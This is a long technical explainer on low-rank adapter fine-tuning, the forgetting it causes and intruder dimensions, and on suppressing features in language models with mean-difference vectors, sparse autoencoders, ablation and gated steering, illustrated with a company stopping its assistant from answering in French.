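Reinforcement learning requires surprisingly little capacity. When Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, a rank-one adapter matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning within experimental noise. On a larger, harder problem set with Qwen3 8B, adapters of different sizes and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically, and models trained either way learned to check their work and backtrack.

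The researchers had expected this from a count of bits. In the type of reinforcement learning they used, called policy gradient, the model writes several answers to each problem. The program scores them and makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. Since the model wrote the answers itself, the score is the only new information, and a score of right or wrong carries at most one bit. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

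10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-one adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained numbers, almost ten times as many. Even if each number stored only one bit, the adapter would have more than enough capacity.

The count is an upper limit. A model that gets every problem wrong receives the same score each time and learns nothing, however many answers it writes. The one-bit limit applies only to methods that learn from a single score at the end of each attempt. Other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more. Thinking Machines applied the count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million scored answers, and predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, though this has not been confirmed.

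Supervised training provides far more information, because the model learns from every token of a wanted answer. Thinking Machines estimates about one bit per token for typical training text. If the support company has 3,000 answers of 50 tokens each, that is 150,000 bits, so by this count even a rank-one adapter would be large enough. It also cites an estimate that networks can store about two bits per trained number. At that rate, a rank-8 adapter, with its 22 million numbers, would fill up at around 44 million tokens. Both figures are for memorising the text word for word, and learning a habit such as answering briefly should take much less capacity.

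### TinyLoRA and the 13-number adapter

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest adapter that still works. They started from LoRA-XS, which needs at least one trained number, in its small matrix R, for every matrix it adapts. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, so the minimum is 560. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds R from a short list of trained numbers v₁ to vᵤ:

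W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the r strongest pieces of W, and each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which set how much each Pᵢ contributes. Several weight matrices can share the same values of vᵢ. If all of them do, the whole model has only u trained numbers, and u can be as low as one. Each weight matrix still changes differently because it has its own U, Σ and V.

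Reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Training 120 parameters brought it to 95 per cent. The size of the improvement is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another. They also give 76 per cent for a smaller model in the same family. Depending on the baseline, training 13 parameters added either 15 percentage points or about three.

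Their tests on harder mathematics give a better idea of the effect. Averaged over six benchmarks, the untrained model scored 40.3, the model with 13 trained numbers 50.1, and the fully fine-tuned model 55.2. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier study, so small differences in set-up may have affected the comparison.

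Supervised training did much worse at this size, scoring 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that it has to absorb more, because a worked solution contains a particular choice of words as well as the reasoning, and the training signal doesn't separate the two. In reinforcement learning, features of an answer that are unrelated to the reward average out over many samples.

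The bit count shows how little the model had to learn. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each give at most 90,000 bits, while the adapter's 13 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold only 208. That is probably too few to teach a model arithmetic, but it could be enough to make the model use a skill it already has. *Bits That Count* (2026) draws this distinction more generally. Its experiments show that when training elicits an existing ability, a few bits, sometimes from a single example, can produce much of a model's best performance, whereas teaching a new ability takes more.

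The result also depends on the model. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models at every level of accuracy, and Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's original training included similar problems. The 13-number adapter is good evidence that reinforcement learning can elicit a skill by training very few numbers, but it doesn't show whether an adapter that small could teach a model the support company's price list.

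### Predicting the rank a dataset needs

Thinking Machines could only roughly estimate when an adapter would run out of capacity. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) presents a method for predicting this accurately. Engram trains models for individual users and updates them as their information changes, so it needs many adapters and wants each to be as small as possible.

The method measures both the dataset and the adapter's capacity in bits. The size of a text is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the original model gives to each token. A token with a probability of one half counts as one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten. A dataset is therefore small for a model that already predicts it well. To measure how much adapters can store, Engram generated synthetic datasets of known size and trained adapters on them.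 In one example, a rank-6 adapter on a single MLP stored 6.67 of 6.75 kilobytes.

Adapters stored less per trained number as the rank increased, so doubling the rank less than doubles the capacity. Engram used these measurements to predict the rank that real datasets require, and reports that the predictions were accurate in various settings. The predicted rank is the rank needed to fit the entire dataset, which suits Engram's purpose of making a model remember a user's information. The support company wants the model to learn a habit, so a lower rank could be enough.

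### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can make a model lose knowledge or skills, and sometimes part of its safety behaviour. Biderman and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, where they trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. As Alderete and colleagues summarise the results, adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples, but not in continued training on plain code and mathematical text. However, the adapted models kept more of their ability on unrelated tests of common sense and science.

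LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the new task about as well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with both methods, to almost the same accuracy, and LoRA did less damage to the model's ability to predict its original training text. However, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. Adapters with α fixed at 8 also forgot considerably more than those with α set to twice the rank, though they were as accurate on the new task.

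### Intruder dimensions

To find out why, Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces with the singular value decomposition. Each piece has a strength σ, an output direction u and an input direction v. After full fine-tuning, the strongest pieces had nearly the same directions and strengths as before. After LoRA, some of the strongest pieces pointed in directions unlike any in the original matrix, and the researchers named these directions intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction y in the tuned matrix is an intruder if

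cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every original direction xᵢ

where the cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two perpendicular ones, and ε is a threshold that the researcher picks.

A direction can be unlike all the original directions, even though together they span the whole space, because it can lie a little way along each. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction equally close to all the original ones has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. Intruders may therefore be compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that adapters amplify faint directions, because a strongly amplified mixture of many faint directions would resemble none of them.

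A low-rank adapter makes its entire change through only a few pieces. If one of them becomes strong enough, it ranks among the matrix's strongest pieces as a new one, called an intruder. In Llama 2 7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, a model trained on mathematics had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one.

More intruders went with more forgetting, but that alone doesn't show that they cause it. So the researchers took finished models and changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix without any further training:

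W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the new task and in forgetting.

| Training data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (RoBERTa), rank 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| Mathematics (Llama 2), rank 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
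| Mathematics (Llama 2), rank 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Code (Llama 2), rank 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

Strengthening the intruders made the models forget more. Weakening an original piece of similar strength also made them forget more, so shrinking just any strong piece doesn't have the same benefit as shrinking an intruder. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting, though they don't cause all of it. In the rank-16 mathematics model, an intruder also held much of what the adapter had learned. Weakening intruders mildly removed little of that learning in most cases, but weakening them severely sometimes removed more.

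### Two conflicting experiments on learning tasks in sequence

Suppose the support company trains its assistant on invoices in spring and on refunds in autumn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, found the reverse in an experiment that differed in several ways. After four tasks, accuracy on the earlier ones had fallen by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA.

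| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base |
| Tasks | Six | Four, the last limited to 2,000 examples |
| Adapter | All layers except the embeddings, several ranks | Query and value matrices, rank 8 |
| Between tasks | Merge the adapter and start a new one | No merging described |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate, LoRA at rank 8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
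| Test on an earlier task | Retrain that task's output layer first | Test the current model directly |
| Forgets more | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |

Pandey gave both methods the same learning rate. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, the adapter's rate should have been about ten times as high. The adapter was also applied only to the attention matrices, the weakest position. The accuracy figures suggest that it barely trained and so had very little to forget. After the last task, full fine-tuning averaged 64.5 per cent over the four tasks and LoRA 59.5 per cent. Adding back what each method forgot gives the average accuracy right after each task was learned. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the three tasks that were followed by further training, so its figure is 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9, or about 79 per cent. For LoRA it is 60 per cent, about what a program would score by always giving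 each task's most common answer.

Pandey's longer run fits this reading. After six tasks, LoRA's accuracy had fallen by 36 to 38 points on one of them, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correct answer is "yes" for about 68 per cent of that test, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose about 36 points.

Pandey reports the lower final accuracy and attributes the low forgetting more to the frozen weights than to low rank. In a separate test, forgetting was 13.2 points when 93 per cent of the weights were frozen, and 3.1 points when all of BERT's layers were frozen and only the classifier on top was trained. Pandey's explanation is probably right, but freezing also limits what the model can learn. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, had 15.5 points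 of forgetting but the highest final accuracy, 67.0 per cent.

In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment, the adapters matched full fine-tuning on the first task, so their later drops in performance were real. The experiment is therefore the better guide to adapters that have learned something, although it covers only one small model. The result also depends on merging. Each merge made one task's intruders a permanent part of the model, and the next adapter added more. The researchers therefore recommend a separate adapter for each task. The support company could keep one for invoices and one for refunds, and neither would damage the other. But the server would have to work out which adapter each customer needs, which would be difficult when a customer asks about both.

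### Attempts to reduce forgetting

Several 2026 methods try to make adapters forget less by controlling how strong their pieces become. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, begin from the observation that adapters leave much of their rank unused. They measure this with the effective rank. To calculate it, divide each piece's strength by the total to get shares pᵢ, and then take

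effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Three equally strong pieces have an effective rank of 3. If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the effective rank is only about 1.9, because the first piece has 80% of the total strength. In the main experiment, a standard adapter with a rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361. The share of the rank in use fell as the rank rose, which may partly explain why Engram's larger adapters stored less per trained number.

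Sawada and Goyal added a term to the training loss that favours spreading the adapter's strength more evenly. They tested it on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa, and measured forgetting on Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for Qwen2.5 0.5B. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

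| Method | New training mixture | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with the added term | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| Full training of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.56 |
| VeRA, TinyLoRA and a similar method | 9.7–11.5 | 13.0–13.2 |

With the added term, the adapter learned more and forgot less. The smallest adapters forgot the least, but they hardly learned the new material. A weaker version of the term also reduced forgetting in two models with 3 billion weights, at every rank from 16 upwards.

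These results complicate the account of intruder dimensions. By Sawada and Goyal's measure, directions with no close counterpart in the original weights held 97 per cent of the strength with the added term and 96 per cent without it, yet the two adapters forgot very different amounts. Full training of the same matrices also put most of its strength into such directions. The two papers measure slightly different things, since Shuttleworth and colleagues count how many of a matrix's strongest pieces are new, while Sawada and Goyal add up shares of strength. Still, forgetting seems to depend less on whether a change is new to the matrix than on how much of it is concentrated in a few strong pieces. The shrinking experiment also fits this explanation, because it weakened a single dominant piece in each matrix.

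*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) limits the strength directly. Its method, SCLoRA, trains the adapter as UΣVᵀ, so the strengths are explicit numbers in Σ. It caps them at a limit set from the distribution of strengths in the original matrix. A second term in the loss keeps the directions within each of U and V close to perpendicular, because overlapping pieces could otherwise add up to a strong one.

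When Wi and Park trained Llama 2 7B on commonsense questions, its perplexity on general web text rose from 7.61 to 15.26 with plain LoRA but only to 10.71 with SCLoRA. SCLoRA also achieved higher accuracy on the new task, at 81.0 per cent against 77.6. Forgetting was more severe when RoBERTa-base learned to recognise paraphrases. Plain LoRA reduced its accuracy on text from its original training from 61.64 per cent to 3.77, while SCLoRA kept it at 32.00, which is still a loss of almost half. Wi and Park also offer a proof that stronger adapters forget more. The proof depends on how sensitive the model is to a change in its least important combination of weights. That sensitivity is probably close to zero in a large network, so the measurements are more convincing than the proof.

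Another approach gives each layer only as much rank as it needs. *Provable Forgetting Bounds Drive Capacity Savings* (2026) introduces DyRA, which keeps a direction only if its strength exceeds a threshold. When Llama 2 7B learned a series of tasks, DyRA matched an adapter with a fixed rank of 8 while using about 31 per cent fewer trained parameters.

In Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests, lower learning rates produced fewer intruders and less forgetting, and moderate reductions left final accuracy about the same. When the support company searches over learning rates, it should therefore score each one on both new support questions and general tasks that the original model handled well.

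## How does feature suppression work?

A low-rank adapter learns its change to the model from examples, whereas feature suppression weakens a chosen direction in the model's activations. The weakening takes a line of arithmetic, and most of the effort goes into finding a direction that represents the unwanted habit and little else. Developers usually find one by comparing the model's average activations on two sets of texts or by using a sparse autoencoder.

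### Comparing averages

To stop its assistant replying in French, the support company can collect some replies in French and some in English, run both sets through the original model and record the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages gives the direction:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the French replies and μ₋ is the mean over the English ones. In a model whose activations have only two entries, two French replies might give (5, 4) and (3, 6), with mean (4, 5), and two English replies might give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference μ₊ − μ₋ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8).

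Averaging cancels whatever varies within each set, such as the topic of each question, but not other differences between the sets. If most of the French replies were about invoices, v would point partly towards invoices, and suppressing it would make the assistant worse at billing questions. The company should therefore use the same replies in both languages. It should also average over only the replies, not the customers' questions, because otherwise v may partly represent reading French, which the assistant still has to do.

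Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built directions for traits and topics such as joy and mathematics. They had a Gemma model write 500 responses that displayed the concept, and averaged the activations over all tokens. The contrasting set was either 500 responses with the opposite trait or 500 texts that the model under study had generated from an empty prompt. They also tried sets of only ten. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) rightly treats the difference between the two sets' average activations as an estimate of the concept's direction, since a small or lopsided sample makes it inaccurate.

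### Sparse autoencoders

Comparing averages gives one direction for a concept the developer already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once, and nobody tells it what to look for. It is a small second network that takes in a language model's activations from one layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list z with one strength per feature, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

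z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, each feature has its own learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0 and a strength of 2.5 stays 2.5. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of features with a nonzero strength and λ sets the price of each one. Without this sparsity penalty, the network could rebuild every activation from a little of everything, and its features would probably mean nothing in particular. With the penalty, it has to describe each activation with a few features that fit it well. This penalty counts features and ignores how strong they are, so it avoids the shrinkage that makes some autoencoders underestimate feature strengths.

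Each feature has one column of W_dec, which the decoder adds to the approximation in proportion to the feature's strength. Researchers normally take this column as the feature's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the encoder's weights only have to detect a feature, so they can also contain whatever helps distinguish it from other signals.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, 32,000 for Qwen3 1.7B and 65,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's activations have only 4,096 entries, so 65,000 directions can't all be perpendicular to one another. Two of the Qwen features studied had a cosine similarity of 0.24 between their directions, so removing 10 units of one also removes 2.4 units of the other.

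Most developers depend on autoencoders that others have trained and released. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found no suitable open autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a popular chat model, so it has no autoencoder results for that model. Comparing averages, which needs no autoencoder, works on any model whose activations the developer can record.

### How features get their labels

After training, an autoencoder's features are numbered but have no labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. If the texts are all in French, for example, the label is "French".

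Such a label describes what activates the feature, but the support company needs to know how the feature affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it produces. A feature that activates on French input could be labelled "French" and still be useless for changing the language of the replies.

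Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was most active on disclaimers in which the model mentions being an AI. The model included such a disclaimer in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Setting the feature to a high strength eliminated the disclaimers, although it should have produced more of them. At a medium strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The researchers conclude that one direction can have different effects at different strengths, so a test at a single strength is not enough to confirm a label.

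Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as predicting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They then scored each pair of feature and tag by how many of the predictions were right and how many of the tagged posts the feature identified. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little measurable effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. The check on output directly addresses Arad and colleagues' objection. Features chosen this way steered a model nearly as well as an adapter on a standard benchmark.

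A developer can also combine the two ways of finding a direction. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares the average strength of every autoencoder feature on texts that show a behaviour and on neutral texts. It then selects the features with the largest differences, adds up their decoder columns and scales the sum to length one. The support company could do this with its French and English replies without using feature labels, although reading the labels of the selected features would be a quick way to check for unrelated topics like invoices.

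### Subtraction, ablation and clamping

Once v has length one, the strength of the feature in an activation h is the component v·h, a single number. Subtraction takes away a fixed amount c of the direction, whatever the activation:

h′ = h − cv

Ablation takes away exactly as much as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) has a component along v of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The table gives the results for three activations, with c = 2.

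| Activation h | Component along v | After subtracting 2v | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | (3.8, −1.6), component 1 | (3.2, −2.4), component 0 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | (−5.2, 1.4), component −2 | (−4, 3), component 0 |
| (−5, 0) | −3 | (−6.2, −1.6), component −5 | (−3.2, 2.4), component 0 |

Suppose (5, 0) comes from a reply in French and (−4, 3) from an English reply about a forgotten password. Subtraction weakens the French component of the first but doesn't remove it. In the password reply, that component is already zero, so ablation changes nothing, but subtraction pushes it to −2. The later layers may rarely have received such a value in training. If most of the company's customers write in English, subtraction alters nearly every reply to correct a few. Subtraction therefore tends to disturb unrelated text more than ablation does.

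Ablation isn't always harmless either. In the last row, ablation strengthened the feature by raising the component from −3 to zero. A component of zero also doesn't always mean that the feature is absent. The average English reply in the earlier example was (1, 1), with a component of 1.4, so setting the component to zero moves it below the normal level for English. A developer could set it to 1.4 instead.

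A partial removal, h − γ(v·h)v with γ between 0 and 1, lies between the two. With γ = ½, the French activation keeps a component of 1.5 and the password reply is unchanged. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) also make each change proportional to the current activation, but apply it to single entries of the activation vector. They argue that shifting a whole vector mixes helpful entries with harmful ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 70.5 per cent unsteered, 73.7 per cent when they steered a whole attention head and 74.5 per cent when they steered one of its 128 entries. They tried every fourth entry, so the last score was the best of about 32 and some of its advantage may be luck.

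Ablation also shortens the activation, in this example from length 5 to length 4. *Angular Steering* (2025) avoids this by rotating the activation within a plane, which could turn (5, 0) into (4, −3). That vector has no component along v and still has length 5.

To clamp a feature, the encoder computes the feature strengths, the developer sets one of them to a chosen value (zero for suppression), and the decoder produces the new activation. The decoder's output is only an approximation, so replacing h with it would discard everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report that inserting an autoencoder's reconstruction into OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot, cut its success rate to zero at every layer except the last. They attribute this to the model choosing its movements from a fixed list, where a small error can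 select the wrong one. Text generation is probably less sensitive to such errors, but discarding the information still has no benefit.

Jørgensen and Hansen follow a procedure from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of autoencoder features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. They save the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ before the edit and add it back afterwards. The decoder is a plain sum over features, so everything the edit leaves alone cancels, and setting feature f to zero comes down to

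h′ = h − z_f w_f

where z_f is the strength the encoder measured and w_f is the feature's decoder column. This is ablation with a different measuring instrument. Suppose w_f is (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder gives (5, 0) a strength of 2.5. The result is (3.5, −2), with a component of 0.5 left over, because the encoder's reading differs from the component of 3. When the feature is below its threshold, z_f is zero and clamping does nothing, so it would leave both (−4, 3) and (−5, 0) as they were. The price is that any French the encoder misses gets through untouched.

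*Where Steering Signals Come From* avoids the reconstruction differently, by using w_f as an ordinary steering vector. This takes less compute because the autoencoder doesn't have to run during the conversation, but it also means the encoder can't detect when the feature is present.

### Suppression as a rank-one adapter

As Glass and colleagues' derivation showed, a developer can also build the removal of v into a weight matrix W with a rank-one change:

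W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

For example, take a matrix whose two columns are the French activation and the password activation from the table, with rows (5, −4) and (0, 3). The row vᵀW contains the component of each column along v, which is (3, 0). Multiplying v by this row gives a matrix with rows (1.8, 0) and (2.4, 0), and subtracting it leaves

W′ = rows (3.2, −4) and (−2.4, 3)

The first column is now the ablated French activation, and the password column is unchanged.

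Written as an adapter, the edit has B = −v, A = vᵀW and a scaling factor of 1, so the company could store it in an adapter file. The developer computes B and A from v instead of learning them from examples, and B is the same for every matrix in the model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering update as a rank-one LoRA update restricted to a single direction.

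That restriction means a suppression can do less than a trained adapter. An adapter can respond to one pattern and add something unrelated to the output, but a suppression's row responds only to inputs for which W's output has a component along v, and the edit only removes that component. The rest of the model determines what replaces the French. The replacement will probably be English if that was the model's next most likely output, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

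Removing more directions raises the rank of the change, up to three for three directions. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to a method that steers a set of autoencoder features. It finds that the effect on later matrices resembles a LoRA update whose rank depends on how many features the method steers for a given input. The argument assumes that the model behaves almost linearly around each activation. Because the set of features changes with the input, no single fixed adapter would reproduce the method.

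Editing one matrix is rarely enough, because others can write French back into the residual stream. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these matrices: the embedding matrices, which supply each token's starting vector and in some models its position, and the output matrices of every attention module and every MLP. If the developer edits all of them, and any biases added with them, nothing added to the stream has a component along v, so the stream has none at any depth. This is equivalent to ablating v at every layer. Ablation at a single layer is weaker, because every later layer can add v back.

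### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Researchers mostly intervene in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a middle layer in their main experiments, and Jørgensen and Hansen used layers 17 and 32 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B. The concept may not be represented yet in early layers, and a change at a late layer has little computation left to influence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering favoured words closely related to the concept more at middle and late layers than at early ones. These are rules of thumb, and developers still try several layers and keep the best. Developers using an autoencoder have fewer choices, because they can only read features at layers for which someone has trained one.

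The edit can also be made at different points within a layer. Adila and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream after the whole layer has finished. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the full layer output, so an edit to the MLP alone misses what comes from attention and from earlier layers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues applied the change at every token of the prompt, while some earlier work applied it only at the last one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied it at every token of the prompt and the reply, including the markers that separate the turns of a chat. For the support company, covering the reply matters most, because the model could switch to French at any word. A suppression written into the weights necessarily applies at every token, because the same matrices process them all.

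Ablation sets its own strength, but subtraction needs a value for c, and the same value can be huge in one model and negligible in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the activations at the layers they steered. It was 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting 10 units is a shift of 29 per cent in Llama and 0.6 per cent in Qwen, so they scaled their tests to match, with strengths of up to 1,000 for Qwen and up to 10 for Llama. (One of those tests weakened a habit of small chat models, which bring up the same few philosophical topics whenever someone asks what fascinates them. Suppressing one feature cut that vocabulary to between 9 and 40 per cent of its usual rate, depending on the model.)

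Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the effects of the strength, c, in a simplified model and then tested the predictions on eleven real models. When c is close to zero, the model's loss on ordinary text rises with the square of c, so halving c cuts the increase to about a quarter. Loss is lowest when c is zero, so any fixed shift makes general prediction at least slightly worse. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, but tests on a million tokens of web text showed the same U-shaped curve.

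At the other extreme, subtracting a very large multiple of v makes the output stop depending on the prompt. Layers rescale an activation to a standard size before using it. If the company subtracted 1,000v in the two-entry model, the French activation would become (−595, −800) and the password activation (−604, −797). After rescaling to length one, both would be roughly (−0.6, −0.8), so the later layers would receive nearly the same input for either prompt.

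*Why Steering Works* tested intermediate strengths of steering vectors, adapters and direct weight changes. With all three, the preference for the target concept at first changed in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. The model's ability to produce a sensible answer was highest near zero strength and declined as the strength increased in either direction. The paper's explanation is that a strong push moves activations out of the region the later layers learned to handle. This fits the curves well, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody has mapped that region.

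Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step search. The developer first finds the strength at which the output breaks down, then searches lower strengths for the one that affects the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The support company could use one set of test questions to count French replies and another to track the model's loss on normal English answers. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the search for each feature because they did not expect one strength to suit them all.

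### Conditional suppression

A fixed subtraction does less damage if the program applies it only where it is needed. Eshraghi and colleagues write this with a gate m, which is 1 for tokens to steer and 0 for the rest. For suppression the formula becomes

h′ = h − mcv

Eshraghi and colleagues' simpler gate uses only the current token's activation and opens when its component along v exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the gate opens for the French activation, which has a component of 3, and 2v is subtracted from it. The password activation passes through unchanged. With this gate, subtraction spares unrelated text much as ablation does. They set the threshold so that the gate opens for a fixed share of tokens, which lets them compare different gates at the same amount of steering.

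This gate can't distinguish a single French word, perhaps a product name, from a reply that is turning French. Their second gate therefore keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have strayed:

ē = (1 − β) ē_previous + βe

Here e is the current token's distance from the desired level and β controls how quickly the average forgets. The program steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

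cut off at 0 and 1. Let β = 0.5, p₀ = 0.1, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.2, and suppose that a French token has e = 2. For the first French token after a long English stretch, ē is 1 and the probability of steering is 0.5. By the third French token in a row ē has risen to 1.75 and the probability to 0.65, although that token is no more French than the first.

In tests with two models and three behaviours, these two gates changed behaviour more than the other gates that steered the same share of tokens, and the gate with memory did best when that share was small. Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that the feedback settles without oscillating, but only for a linear approximation of how the model responds.

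Some other conditional methods intervene when a particular autoencoder feature is active, some intervene when the model is very uncertain about the next token, and some go back and regenerate a passage that has gone wrong. All of them need code that runs alongside the model, so the company couldn't ship one as an ordinary set of edited weights.

### What happens inside the model

A change to the residual stream can affect the reply in several ways. In an attention module, each token has a query, which the module compares with the keys of earlier tokens. The closer a key matches the query, the more the module copies of that earlier token's value, which is the information the token passes on. Steering could therefore change which tokens the module draws on, or the content it copies from them. It could also act through the MLPs, or directly on the choice of the next word.

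The evidence so far suggests that steering depends little on how attention matches queries with keys. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) tested this in three model families. Holding all attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 per cent on average, while holding the values that attention copies fixed reduced it by 64 per cent.

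*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5 Math 7B, a vector added just before the last layer worked mainly through that layer's MLP and directly on the output, and left the attention pattern largely unchanged. A vector added after the last layer made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To", and adding that word alone to the start of the answer gave about three quarters of the same improvement. The mechanism was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, because no single attention head accounted for the part of the effect that went through attention.

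Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that steering can badly disrupt attention when the vector is added to the queries. If r is the vector and λ its strength, the score for an earlier token with key k changes by λ(r·k)/√d, where d is the number of entries in the key. Tokens with different keys get different changes, so attention shifts between them. In their tests, with around 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80 per cent of the attention, and stronger steering moved more attention away from those tokens. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, which changed the residual stream, but it is a reason for the support company to make its change in the residual stream too, especially if the assistant has to find details in long conversations.

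All three studies shifted activations by a fixed vector, and ablation may affect the model through different pathways. Sinii and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about using one direction throughout the model. When they added a vector at an early layer, the resulting shift in activations soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors that worked best at later layers. If French behaves the same way, the direction the company measures at layer 15 could be a poor match for how layer 25 represents French, and removing that direction from every matrix might miss part of the feature.

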